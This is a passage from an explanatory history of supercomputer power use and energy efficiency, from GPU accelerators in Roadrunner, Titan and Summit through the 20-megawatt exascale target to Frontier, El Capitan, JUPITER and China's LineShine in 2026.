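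It's also unclear whether the efficiency of leading machines had ever improved much faster over a long period. From the Cray-1 in 1976 to ASCI Red in 1999, it rose about 2,000-fold, which is also a doubling every 2.1 years. This figure somewhat understates the gain because it compares the Cray-1's peak speed with ASCI Red's Linpack result.

The slowdown in speed is clearer. According to Koomey, the performance of the fastest machines doubled every year from 2002 to 2009 but only every 2.3 years in the following decade. Benhari and colleagues place the break in 2013. Either way, the slowdown came at least four years after clock speeds had stalled, because laboratories had kept up the old pace by buying more cores and more electricity. They couldn't do this for long, since another tenfold rise in power would have brought the top machines to between 100 and 200 megawatts, and American planners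 wanted an exascale machine to use no more than 20. Koomey's two rates for 2009 to 2019 imply that power stopped growing, since efficiency improved slightly faster than speed.

Efficiency that doubles every 2.1 years grows about 27-fold in a decade. Five generations of smaller transistors at a fixed voltage would have made machines only about five times as efficient. The other factor of five had to come from small further cuts in voltage and from new designs, chiefly accelerators.

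## 2008 to 2018: accelerators enter leadership machines

An accelerator is a chip that works alongside a general-purpose processor (a CPU) and takes over the parts of a program that repeat the same arithmetic on many numbers. Most accelerators in leading machines have been graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers developed to draw images in computer games. A GPU does more arithmetic per joule than a CPU, even though its transistors are no better, because it uses less energy on everything other than arithmetic.

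### Where a processor's energy goes

A CPU has to fetch each instruction and the numbers it needs before doing arithmetic. A fast CPU also predicts which way a program will branch, so that it can start on later instructions early, and reorders instructions to keep its arithmetic units busy. These techniques make a single sequence of instructions finish sooner, but they use a lot of energy. In a talk for the GPU maker Nvidia, Keckler (2011) broke down the power use of two processors. In the Alpha 21264, a fast CPU of the late 1990s, the arithmetic units used 4 percent of the power, while fetching, renaming and issuing instructions used 32 percent. A simple embedded processor, which ran its instructions in order, still used only 6 percent for arithmetic.

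A GPU leaves out most of this machinery. In a later talk, Keckler (2015) compared a CPU core with a GPU core that had no branch prediction, register renaming or reordering. The GPU instead runs thousands of threads, which are separate sequences of instructions, and when one thread has to wait for data, another takes its turn. In Nvidia's chips, threads run in groups of 32 that move in step. The chip fetches one instruction, and the whole group carries it out on different numbers. If all the overhead could be shared in this way, the energy would be

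energy per operation = arithmetic + overhead / threads in step

By Keckler's figures for 2011, a 64-bit multiplication and addition used 50 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a complete instruction on a fast CPU used 1,000 to 2,000. At the low end of that range, the overhead beyond the arithmetic is 950 picojoules. Sharing this overhead among 32 threads reduces it to about 30 picojoules each, so each operation uses about 80 picojoules instead of 1,000.

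Real savings are smaller, because each thread still needs its own numbers and the chip uses energy to move them. Nvidia (2012) gave 1,690 picojoules per instruction for an Intel CPU and 225 for its own GPU, a ratio of 7.5. This ratio overstates the GPU's advantage, since one CPU instruction can also work on several numbers at once. HPCwire's *The 2012 Performance Per Watt Wars* (2012) reports that the analyst David Kanter found a gap of only about two to one for complete chips, with Nvidia's Fermi GPU at close to 3 gigaflop/s per watt and most supercomputer CPUs below 1.5.

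Running threads in step also makes programming harder. If a program treats warm and cold patches of ocean differently and a group of 32 threads contains both, the group has to run both sets of instructions one after the other, with some of its arithmetic units idle each time. The programmer also has to find thousands of operations that don't depend on each other's results.

Moving data was the other difficulty, because a GPU of this period had its own memory, connected to the CPU by a slow link. In a lecture on GPU design, the computer scientist David Black-Schaffer gave typical speeds of 140 gigabytes per second for the GPU's memory, 30 for the CPU's memory and 5 for the link. At those speeds, sending one gigabyte across the link takes 200 milliseconds. The GPU can then read it in 7 milliseconds, while the CPU needs 33. If reading the data limits the program's speed, the GPU finishes first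 only when the program reads the same data at least eight times.

### Roadrunner and the Cell chip

The first accelerated machine to lead the TOP500 was Roadrunner, which IBM built for the Los Alamos laboratory. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*, it was the first computer to pass one petaflop/s, reaching 1.026 petaflop/s in June 2008. (Bell's timeline credits a Blue Gene, but lists a speed and core count close to Roadrunner's.) Its accelerator, the Cell, was an improved version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 console. Roadrunner had about 12,000 Cells and 6,000 ordinary processors, according to Feldman (2013), *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age*. Each Cell had eight vector units and a peak of over 100 gigaflop/s, more than the whole CM-5 reached on Linpack in 1993.

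The June 2009 TOP500 list is a good test of Roadrunner's design because the second-place machine was nearly as fast but used only CPUs. Roadrunner reached 1.105 petaflop/s at 2,483 kilowatts, while Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge, reached 1.059 petaflop/s at 6,950 kilowatts. Roadrunner was therefore almost three times as energy-efficient.

Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in March 2013, when it was still the 22nd fastest machine in the world. Cielo, a Cray machine, took over some of its work. Cielo had the advantage of using only ordinary CPUs and being much easier to program, but Feldman says it drew nearly 4 megawatts for 1.4 petaflop/s, which is about Roadrunner's peak speed. It therefore doesn't fit the description in *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer* (Bryan, 2013), which reported that something smaller, faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient had replaced the $121 million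 machine. Other newer computers did use less power. AIwire (2013) mentions two that matched Roadrunner's speed with 1,177 and 493 kilowatts, compared with Roadrunner's 2,345.

IBM had also cancelled the Cell's reported successor in 2009, so a laboratory that rewrote its programs for Roadrunner would have had no newer machine to run them on. Rewriting them for GPUs was safer, because Nvidia had released its CUDA programming tools in 2006 and the games market gave the company a reason to keep making faster chips.

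### Tianhe-1A

In November 2010 a GPU machine took first place. Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, China, had 14,336 Intel CPUs and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. It ran Linpack at 2.57 petaflop/s and drew 4,040 kilowatts. The machines in third and fourth place also used Nvidia GPUs.

In a statement reprinted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA Tesla GPUs Power World's Fastest Supercomputer*, Nvidia claimed that matching Tianhe-1A's speed with CPUs alone would take more than 12 megawatts, which implies that the GPUs saved about two thirds of the power. The company's own table of the five fastest machines suggests a smaller saving. In that table, NVIDIA (2010) lists Hopper, an American machine without GPUs, at 1.05 petaflop/s and 2.93 megawatts. At Hopper's efficiency, Tianhe-1A's speed would have taken about 7 megawatts, and at Jaguar's about 10. The GPUs therefore saved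 somewhat less than half the power in the first comparison and about 60 percent in the second.

### From Jaguar to Titan

Oak Ridge turned Jaguar into a GPU machine, Titan, in the same cabinets. This allows a fairer comparison than one between different sites, whose machines also differ in age, network and cooling. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2011) announced that Cray would first replace Jaguar's processors, memory and network, and then add the GPUs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Moving to Titan* explains that one 16-core CPU replaced two six-core CPUs in each of the 18,688 nodes. Cray finished this first stage in February 2012 and began adding the GPUs that October.

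Redmond Channel Partner's *Energy Department Supercomputer Poised To Be World's Fastest* (2008) explains that 84 of Jaguar's 284 cabinets belonged to an older part of the machine. The other 200, the same number as Titan had, held 18,688 nodes with 12 cores each, or 224,256 cores. TOP500's *November 2009* (2009) lists almost exactly that many cores for the Linpack run, so the older cabinets took no part in it.

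| | Jaguar, November 2009 | Jaguar, June 2012 | Titan, November 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors in each node | two 6-core CPUs | one 16-core CPU | one 16-core CPU, one GPU |
| Cabinets | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Linpack speed (petaflop/s) | 1.76 | 1.94 | 17.59 |
| Share of peak (%) | 75 | 74 | 65 |
| Power (kW) | 6,950 | 5,142 | 8,209 |
| Power per cabinet (kW) | 35 | 26 | 41 |
| Megaflop/s per watt | 253 | 377 | 2,143 |

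The June 2012 figures come from TOP500, and the Titan figures come from TOP500's *November 2012* (2012). By June 2012, 960 nodes already had a GPU for testing, but the Linpack run seems to have left those GPUs out. TOP500 lists a peak of 2.63 petaflop/s, while Oak Ridge gives 3.3 with the test GPUs included. The middle column therefore shows roughly the effect of the new CPUs alone, which improved efficiency by about half. The GPUs then multiplied efficiency by another 5.7.

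Over the whole upgrade, speed rose by a factor of 10 and power use by a factor of 1.18, so efficiency rose by a factor of 8.5. Speed is the product of efficiency and power use, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the gain between them. Efficiency accounts for log(8.47)/log(10), or 93 percent, of the gain in speed, and added power use for the other 7 percent.

The least certain figure is Jaguar's power, 6,950 kilowatts. TOP500's *Jaguar* gives the same figure for the machine's earlier version, which had four-core processors and ran at 1.06 petaflop/s, so perhaps nobody measured the power again after the change to six cores. If the true figure was 20 percent lower, power rose by 48 percent and efficiency by a factor of 6.8, so efficiency would still explain most of the gain.

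Oak Ridge could have used the new chips to save electricity. At Titan's efficiency, matching Jaguar's original speed would have taken about 820 kilowatts and 20 cabinets. Power fell by a quarter after the first phase, if the 2009 figure is right, but the GPUs then added 3 megawatts. By the earlier measure of rebound, the extra speed used up about 121 percent of the possible saving. The laboratory had prepared for an even larger increase, since Data Center Knowledge reported before the upgrade that Titan would need 10 to 11 megawatts and that Jaguar's cooling system could handle the new machine.

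The prices of Jaguar and Titan are harder to compare. The Titan upgrade cost more than $97 million, according to Digital Engineering's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory To Deploy New Supercomputer* (2011), but it reused the old cabinets. HPCwire's *ORNL Makes a Peta Commitment to Cray* (2006) reported that Jaguar's price was part of a $200 million contract for several upgrades and a new petaflop/s machine, and that Cray refused to break down the total. The later change to six-core processors raised Jaguar's speed by two thirds. It came under a government award of $19.9 million, recorded in ProPublica's *Recovery Tracker* (2012).

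### The case against accelerators

Titan's tenfold gain was measured on Linpack, which suits GPUs better than most scientific programs do. People at Oak Ridge and Cray had warned against judging a computer by such results. In HPCwire's 2006 report, Oak Ridge's Thomas Zacharia called petaflops an "incomplete and inadequate description" of what any system can do. After Jaguar took first place in 2009, eWeek's *Cray Jaguar Takes Top Supercomputer Spot from IBM Roadrunner* quoted Cray as saying it designed its machines for users' applications and not for "low-level benchmark tests". Cray used the same argument to promote Blue Waters, a machine for the University of Illinois that cost more than $188 million. Cray's chief executive promised "real, sustained petascale performance" on a broad range of scientific programs, according to the University of Illinois' *NCSA, Cray partner on sustained-petascale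 Blue Waters supercomputer* (2011). Cray was selling Titan at the same time, so it evidently didn't see this argument as a reason to avoid GPUs.

Intel engineers disputed the claims for GPUs more directly. Some researchers had reported that their programs ran 100 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues tuned a set of highly parallel calculations for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only about 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in this result, but Oak Ridge, which had the opposite interest, reported something similar. Buddy Bland, who directed the Titan project, said that reworking a program to expose more parallelism typically doubled its speed even without a GPU, and that using the GPU then doubled it again.

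Only the second doubling is due to the accelerator, because a machine without GPUs would also have gained the first. Titan drew 1.6 times as much power as Jaguar did in June 2012. A program that ran twice as fast would therefore do only 1.25 times as much work per joule, compared with 5.7 times as much for Linpack. Bland's programs ran on an older GPU than Titan's, so the finished machine probably did better.

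The benefit depended on how much of a program could move to the GPU. On Linpack, Titan was 9.1 times as fast as the machine without GPUs. A program had to run 1.6 times as fast to make up for the extra power. By Amdahl's law, that meant speeding up at least 42 percent of its running time by a factor of 9.1. The real threshold was probably lower, since an idle GPU draws less power than a busy one. A program with 90 percent of its work moved to the GPU ran about five times as fast, while one with only 20 percent moved used more electricity than before.

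Programmers also had to rewrite their code for GPUs. "We have to figure out how to restructure the algorithms", an Oak Ridge scientist said in Route Fifty's *The making of a supercomputing champ* (2012). The laboratory gave selected researchers early access to the 960 test GPUs and had a team prepare six applications. When people complained about the effort, Bland replied that CPUs were also becoming more parallel, so programmers had to find more parallel work whichever chip they used. That is a reasonable answer for programs still in development, but less so for old ones that worked well enough.

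Efficient machines didn't need accelerators. Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q at Livermore, held first place just before Titan. It used 1.6 million simple CPU cores to reach 16.3 petaflop/s at 7,890 kilowatts, so Titan was less than 4 percent more efficient. In *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues found both Blue Gene/Q and accelerated machines at the top of the November 2012 Green500, well ahead of conventional designs. But IBM had to design Blue Gene's chips for a small market, while GPU makers could also sell to gamers. Feldman called accelerators the only commodity technology that could deliver several petaflop/s within a reasonable power budget. Blue Gene/Q was the last Blue Gene model, and Livermore's next leading machine, Sierra, used GPUs.

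Most buyers were slower to adopt accelerators. TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) counted 28 machines with GPUs among the 500, and two years later 62, or about one in eight, had an accelerator of some kind.

### Summit

Oak Ridge again chose GPUs for Titan's successor, Summit, which started work in 2018 with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, six in each node. That November it ran Linpack at 143.5 petaflop/s and drew about 9.8 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Summit at 13 megawatts because it counts capacity, not the draw during Linpack. Summit was 8.2 times as fast as Titan and 6.8 times as efficient, and it drew about 19 percent more power, almost the same increase as from Jaguar to Titan. Oak Ridge kept Titan running until August 2019, so for about a year the two machines together could draw 18 megawatts.

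Efficiency improved faster than some specialists had expected. Subramaniam and colleagues had extended the trend of 2009 to 2012 and predicted that the five most efficient machines of 2018 would average 5.8 gigaflop/s per watt. Summit, which was built for speed, reached 14.7. The researchers had fitted a straight line, which adds the same amount every six months, but efficiency had historically grown by a roughly constant percentage.

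The V100 also had tensor cores, units that earlier GPUs lacked, which multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers in a single step. Nvidia added them because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and 16-bit arithmetic is precise enough for most of it. With tensor cores, a V100 could reach about 125 teraflop/s, compared with less than 8 in 64-bit arithmetic. Summit's GPUs together had a theoretical peak of about 3.5 exaflop/s on their tensor cores, four years before Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 to reach one exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic.

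## 2007 to 2024: the 20-megawatt target for exascale machines

At Summit's efficiency in 2018, running at one exaflop/s would have taken 68 megawatts. By then American planners had been working for a decade towards a machine that could reach that speed on 20 megawatts.

The 20-megawatt target comes from a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2007 DARPA asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, whether ordinary progress in chips could make computers 1,000 times more capable by 2015. Kogge recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the previous thousandfold increase had taken twice as long. His 22-person group reported in September 2008. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the full report.

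### Why 20 megawatts

Kogge's group started from the size of a machine room, and wanted an exascale machine to fit where a petaflop/s machine of 2010 would fit, in several thousand square feet with several megawatts of power. Because this was so hard, DARPA let them assume some growth, perhaps a factor of two, up to a limit of 500 racks and 20 megawatts. The group mostly ignored cost, and wanted a figure somewhat above that of the largest machines of the day, but not so high that only specialised defence agencies could install one.

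The 20 megawatts cover only the electronics, so the right figure to compare with the target is the system power on the TOP500 list, which also leaves out the building. The group estimated that a typical data centre of 2007 drew 2.6 to 3.1 watts from the grid for every watt that reached the chips, because of losses in power conversion and cooling. A 20-megawatt machine in such a building would have needed 52 to 63 megawatts. The group thought engineers could cut the conversion losses to less than 10 percent of the total by designing the building's whole power supply as one system.

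The Department of Energy adopted the 20-megawatt figure. The department held public meetings about exascale computing in 2007 and scientific workshops from late 2008, according to the Exascale Initiative Steering Committee. *Exascale Research* (2011) gives the department's announced goal as an exascale system in 2018 that would draw 20 megawatts. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* adds a purchase price limit of $200 million.

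The price limit suggests a second reason for 20 megawatts, and it is the one people usually give. By a common rule of thumb, a megawatt of electricity costs about a million dollars a year. A megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so the rule assumes about 11 cents for each. Over a life of five years, a 20-megawatt machine would cost

20 megawatts × 5 years × $1 million = $100 million

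in electricity, or half its maximum purchase price. At 100 megawatts the electricity would cost $500 million, two and a half times as much as the machine. Every megawatt that designers could save was worth $5 million to the laboratory.

The leading machines cost more than a year of their electricity. By the rule of thumb, Titan used about $8 million of electricity a year, less than a tenth of the price of its upgrade. Subramaniam and colleagues exaggerated energy costs when they wrote that by 2008 a year's energy for high-performance systems cost more than the systems themselves.

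### Twenty picojoules per operation

At one exaflop/s, each picojoule per operation requires one megawatt, so the 20-megawatt target allows 20 picojoules per operation. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, gives this conversion. Titan used 467 picojoules per operation.

The 20-megawatt budget had to cover the whole machine, but Kogge's group calculated that the arithmetic units alone would draw more than that with the fast circuits of 2008. Slower circuits at a lower voltage could bring this down to about 10 megawatts, but the machine would then need hundreds of millions of them working at once.

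Moving data was a bigger problem. The group estimated that sending one bit would take 1 to 3 picojoules for each stage of the transfer, such as crossing a chip or going from one rack to the next. If a program moves one byte for every operation, each stage adds 8 to 24 megawatts. A program that fetched a new 64-bit number, which is 8 bytes, for every operation would need 64 to 192 megawatts per stage.

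JASON also calculated that with 2013 hardware, an exascale machine would need 1.3 gigawatts to fetch one 64-bit number from memory for each operation. JASON expected this to fall only to 320 megawatts by 2020. Even if the 2020 machine used all of its 20 megawatts for memory, it could fetch only one number for every 16 operations. Such a machine would suit programs that use each number many times before fetching the next. Linpack does this, but many of the department's own programs did not.

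Kogge's group worked out three possible designs. The first used future versions of conventional server processors, and under realistic assumptions it was hardly more efficient than such machines were in 2008. The second used simple, slow cores like Blue Gene's and missed the target by a factor of 10.

For the third, they started from scratch, with circuits and memory chips that nobody had tried commercially at scale. *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009) describes a machine with 742 cores on each chip and 166 million cores in total, filling 583 racks and drawing about 68 megawatts. It exceeded both of DARPA's limits and had only 3.6 petabytes of memory, or one byte for every 280 operations per second. Kogge expected the conventional path to reach exascale around 2020 at best, again with little memory.

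DARPA was interested in smaller computers too. At 20 picojoules per operation, a petaflop/s machine would draw 20 kilowatts and fit in a rack or two in an ordinary department's computer room, while a teraflop/s machine would draw 20 watts and fit in a drone. Kogge pointed out that the computer industry had always shrunk each generation of leading machines into a smaller box, and that this had made the next generation of large machines possible. DARPA's next programme aimed for a petaflop/s in a single rack, though with a looser power limit of 57 kilowatts.

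### Forecasts from 66 to 7,000 megawatts

Even before Kogge's group had finished, some estimates were far above 20 megawatts. A slide from NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre at the Berkeley laboratory, lists several estimates. A department report projected 130 megawatts by extending existing designs. The DARPA study's total so far was 60 megawatts, including 20 for memory. The Berkeley laboratory had estimated that a climate computer would need 20 megawatts if its design followed the Blue Gene trend and 179 if it used conventional AMD processors.

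The highest power estimates for an exascale machine came from scaling up existing technology. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Kogge multiplied the planned Blue Waters machine by 100 and got 1,500 megawatts. Miller (2010) reported in *Exascale Computing = GigaWatts of Power* that experts thought an exascale machine might need as much as 7,000 megawatts with the technology of the day. Both figures showed how much efficiency had to improve before an exascale machine was built, and neither was a forecast of what anyone would build.

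Estimates also depended on how much data the machine would move, so much of the apparent disagreement about hardware was about which programs it should run. Slides from the HPC User Forum, an association of supercomputer users, estimate that a machine built with conventional technology would need 62.5 megawatts for processors, 125 for memory and 24 for the network, or about 212 in total. At the slides' 31 picojoules per bit, 125 megawatts is enough for half a byte of memory traffic per operation, while JASON's 1.3 gigawatts allows eight bytes.

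By late 2012, forecasters could use Titan as a baseline. Subramaniam and colleagues calculated that the target required 56.8 times Titan's performance for only 2.4 times its power, so efficiency had to rise about 23-fold. That is four and a half doublings, which would take about seven years at the long-run rate for computers in general, one doubling every 1.57 years. Yet they thought the target looked unachievable even at that rate. They projected 6.9 gigaflop/s per watt for 2020, far below the 50 that the target required. This projection came from the same straight-line fit that turned out too low for 2018.

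Kirk Cameron, a co-founder of the Green500, was also doubtful. AIwire's *An ExaFlop Under 20 Megawatts by 2019?* reports his talk at a conference in November 2012. By then the Department of Energy had moved its date to 2019, and Cameron had heard it was slipping to 2022. He didn't believe either date would be met. Efficiency had risen sixfold in five years, but power use had also risen two and a half times, and he expected about 66 megawatts per exaflop/s around 2020. Much of the recent gain in efficiency had come from GPUs, and Cameron said designers needed "another thing like the GPU" but saw nothing like it coming.

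Cameron was more cautious than he needed to be, given his own numbers. If efficiency had kept growing sixfold every five years from Titan's level, it would have reached about 38 gigaflop/s per watt by late 2020, or 27 megawatts per exaflop/s. He hoped instead for software that lowers a processor's power when its workload is light. He had co-founded a company that sold such software.

| Estimate | Basis | Megawatts for one exaflop/s | Five years of electricity ($ million) |
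|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | technology of 2010 | up to 7,000 | up to 35,000 |
| IEEE Spectrum | 100 times Blue Waters | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| HPC User Forum | conventional technology | 212 | 1,060 |
| Subramaniam and colleagues | straight-line trend to 2020 | 144 | 720 |
| Kogge | clean-sheet design for 2015 | 68 | 340 |
| AIwire (Cameron) | trend to about 2020 | 66 | 330 |
| Target | | 20 | 100 |

JASON came closest in April 2013, when its members judged that someone could probably build a 20-megawatt machine with a peak of one exaflop/s within six to ten years, between 2019 and 2023. They saw no national security need for exascale by a particular date and worried that such a machine would have too little memory for much of the department's work. They recommended machines of 1, 10 and then 100 petaflop/s, with better memory and a power limit of 5 megawatts. At 100 petaflop/s, a 5-megawatt machine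 can use 50 picojoules per operation, two and a half times the 20 picojoules that the exascale target allowed.

### Research contracts and a looser limit

The department kept the exascale goal and paid chip makers to work on it. After smaller awards starting in 2012, in 2017 it announced $258 million over three years for six companies: AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the total cost of the programme, called PathForward, which brought its budget to at least $430 million. PathForward paid for research on processors, memory and networks that the companies could also use in their ordinary products.

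The department also relaxed the limit. Its Exascale Computing Project, which prepared the software and hardware, aimed for a machine that would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. The 2018 call for bids that led to Frontier and El Capitan allowed up to 40.

Budgets had also grown, to between $400 million and $600 million per machine. By the rule of thumb, five years of electricity at 40 megawatts would cost $200 million, or a third to a half of the purchase price, compared with half in the original plan. If the department was mainly concerned with the balance between electricity and hardware costs, it hadn't relaxed its standard.

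### Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passed one exaflop/s on Linpack in June 2022, seven years after DARPA's original date and four after the department's. Its first listed result was 1.102 exaflop/s at 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s. Oak Ridge later raised the speed. Three more machines followed, and the TOP500 list of November 2025 gives these figures for the four:

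| Machine | Site | Linpack speed (exaflop/s) | System power (MW) | MW per exaflop/s | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1.353 | 24.61 | 18 | 55 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 1.012 | 38.70 | 38 | 26 |
| El Capitan | Livermore, California | 1.809 | 29.69 | 16 | 61 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 15.79 | 16 | 63 |

Three of the four need less than 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, as does China's LineShine. Only JUPITER draws less than 20 megawatts in total, so no American machine met DARPA's original limit.

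Aurora missed the 20-megawatt target by almost a factor of two, partly because on Linpack it reached only about half of its theoretical peak of 1.98 exaflop/s. Its power divided by that peak is 19.5 megawatts per exaflop/s, so it would have met the target as JASON defined it, since JASON's forecast was for peak speed. Kogge's group, however, had required a full exaflop/s on Linpack.

The accelerators used in Titan and Summit also made the target reachable. Summit's 14.7 gigaflop/s per watt already matched Kogge's clean-sheet design, and Frontier improved on it by a factor of 3.7. GPUs kept getting better, though Cameron had wanted something new to repeat the gain they had brought. Frontier's first result, nine and a half years after Titan's, was about 24 times as efficient. Efficiency had doubled every 2.1 years, the rate Koomey measured for leading machines between 2009 and 2019.

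JASON was right about memory. Its target for an exascale machine was 50 petabytes, and Frontier has roughly 9. Frontier has one byte of memory for about every 150 operations per second, while the petaflop/s machines that JASON used as its baseline had one for every six or seven. Frontier's designers saved power and money by using less memory, but this made the machine less suitable for programs that need a lot of data for each calculation.

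### What the ceiling restrained

The target held up well as a limit on energy per operation but did much less to limit total power. Frontier is 77 times as fast as Titan and draws three times the power, whereas the plan had called for 56.8 times the speed and 2.4 times the power. At El Capitan's efficiency, a 20-megawatt machine would have reached 1.2 exaflop/s. Livermore could have had an exascale machine within the original limit, but it bought one that was about 50 percent faster and drew about 50 percent more power.

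The 20-megawatt limit may have delayed the first exascale machine. In 2018 a laboratory could in principle have ordered seven times Summit's hardware and run it on 68 megawatts. The electricity would have cost about $340 million over five years, more than the original plan's entire purchase budget. But the hardware would also have exceeded that budget, so the power limit can't fully explain any delay.

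It's also hard to tell whether the target made chips more efficient. The efficiency of leading machines improved no faster between Titan and Frontier than it had in the years around 2010, and AMD and Nvidia had other customers who wanted efficient chips. Without the research contracts, though, progress might have slowed, since each new generation of transistors was bringing smaller power savings. A European programme bought JUPITER, the most efficient of the four, but its accelerators came from Nvidia, which had received PathForward money, so its efficiency doesn't settle the question.

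The supply of electricity was never the obstacle. While Kogge's group was meeting in 2007, Microsoft was reportedly building a data centre near Chicago with an initial supply of up to 40 megawatts. The group estimated that, after the losses typical of the time, this would have run 13 to 15 megawatts of computing, about two thirds of the power it was allowing for an exascale machine in 2015.

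## The power of the first-ranked machine from 1993 to November 2026

The power limits of the exascale programme applied only to American laboratories. China's LineShine, which led the lists of June and November 2026, draws 42.2 megawatts, more than any leader before it and slightly more than the loosest American limit. The table shows the machines that have held first place since 1993. The figures come from TOP500, except ASCI Red's power, which comes from Bell. Several machines grew while they were in first place, so each date is for the result shown.

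| Machine | Date of result | Linpack speed (teraflop/s) | System power (MW) | Megaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 0.060 | missing | missing |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | November 1993 | 0.124 | missing | missing |
| Intel Paragon | June 1994 | 0.143 | missing | missing |
| Hitachi SR2201 | June 1996 | 0.232 | missing | missing |
| CP-PACS | November 1996 | 0.368 | missing | missing |
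| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.07 | missing | missing |
| ASCI Red, upgraded | November 1999 | 2.38 | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| ASCI White | November 2000 | 4.9 | missing | missing |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 35.9 | 3.20 | 11 |
| Blue Gene/L | November 2005 | 281 | 1.43 | 196 |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1,026 | 2.35 | 438 |
| Jaguar | November 2009 | 1,759 | 6.95 | 253 |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2,570 | 4.04 | 636 |
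| K | November 2011 | 10,510 | 12.66 | 830 |
| Sequoia | June 2012 | 16,320 | 7.89 | 2,070 |
| Titan | November 2012 | 17,590 | 8.21 | 2,140 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33,860 | 17.81 | 1,900 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93,010 | 15.37 | 6,050 |
| Summit | November 2018 | 143,500 | 9.78 | 14,700 |
| Fugaku | November 2020 | 442,010 | 29.90 | 14,800 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1,102,000 | 21.1 | 52,200 |
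| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1,742,000 | 29.6 | 58,900 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198,000 | 42.22 | 52,100 |

Early TOP500 entries rarely include power. The figure is missing for the upgraded ASCI Red on all thirteen lists where that machine appears. The best clue to the power of the first leaders is the June 1997 entry for an enlarged Numerical Wind Tunnel, then ranked third. It lists 167 processors and 498 kilowatts, or about 3 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, the 140-processor version that led in 1993 would have drawn about 420 kilowatts, half as much as ASCI Red in 1999. Feng's group reported that ASCI White achieved less than 4 megaflop/s per watt, which implies that it drew at least 1.8 megawatts.

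### K, Tianhe-2, TaihuLight and Fugaku

Fujitsu built K in Kobe for RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. It took first place in June 2011 at 8.16 petaflop/s, with 68,544 eight-core processors and no accelerators. K is named after *kei*, the Japanese word for ten quadrillion, and it passed ten quadrillion operations a second in November 2011. It used two and a half times as much energy per operation as Sequoia, which took over first place in June 2012.

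China's National University of Defense Technology developed Tianhe-2 with the company Inspur. Each of Tianhe-2's 16,000 nodes had two ordinary Intel processors and three Xeon Phis, Intel's accelerator at the time. The machine was nearly twice as fast as Titan but slightly less efficient, so it drew more than twice the power. It held first place on six lists in a row. TaihuLight, in Wuxi, then replaced it, running 2.7 times as fast on 14 percent less power. TaihuLight's users worked on climate models, life sciences and manufacturing.

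Fugaku, K's successor at RIKEN, was the first top-ranked machine to use Arm processors, a design best known from mobile phones. It was three times as fast as Summit and almost exactly as efficient, so it also drew three times the power. This is the clearest example in the table of an increase in speed without a gain in efficiency.

### LineShine

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. Its chief designer was Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that the machine uses Chinese-designed chips and no GPUs or other accelerators, unlike the other four exascale machines.

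The processor, the LX2, has 304 cores and runs at 1.55 gigahertz. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores, and therefore 45,360 processors, each drawing about 930 watts including its share of memory and network. Dividing the theoretical peak speed by the number of cores and the clock speed gives 128 operations per core per cycle, compared with 32 for Fugaku. This higher number of operations per cycle probably explains much of how a machine without accelerators became so efficient. A GPU saves energy by using one instruction for many numbers, and a processor core with very wide arithmetic units can do the same. A slow clock also helps, as it did in Blue Gene/L.

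TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's efficiency as 52.07 gigaflop/s per watt, compared with 60.94 for El Capitan. Frontier had about the same efficiency as LineShine four years earlier. LineShine uses 12.5 megawatts more than El Capitan. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine's speed would have taken 36.1 megawatts, so roughly half of the difference comes from its higher speed and half from its lower efficiency.

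LineShine's benchmark run solved a system of 37.6 million equations (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which takes about four and a half hours at the machine's speed. At 42.2 megawatts, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours. The Earth Simulator's run in 2002 took longer but used only about 21 megawatt-hours.

The ranking by efficiency changes on other tests. HPCG, a companion benchmark, needs much more data for each calculation than Linpack. LineShine ranks first on TOP500's HPCG list at 22.0 petaflop/s, which is 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, which is six years older, reaches 16.0 petaflop/s. If both machines draw as much power on HPCG as on Linpack, Fugaku does slightly more work per joule than LineShine, although it is less than a third as efficient on Linpack. LineShine is therefore faster on programs that resemble HPCG mainly because it uses more electricity.

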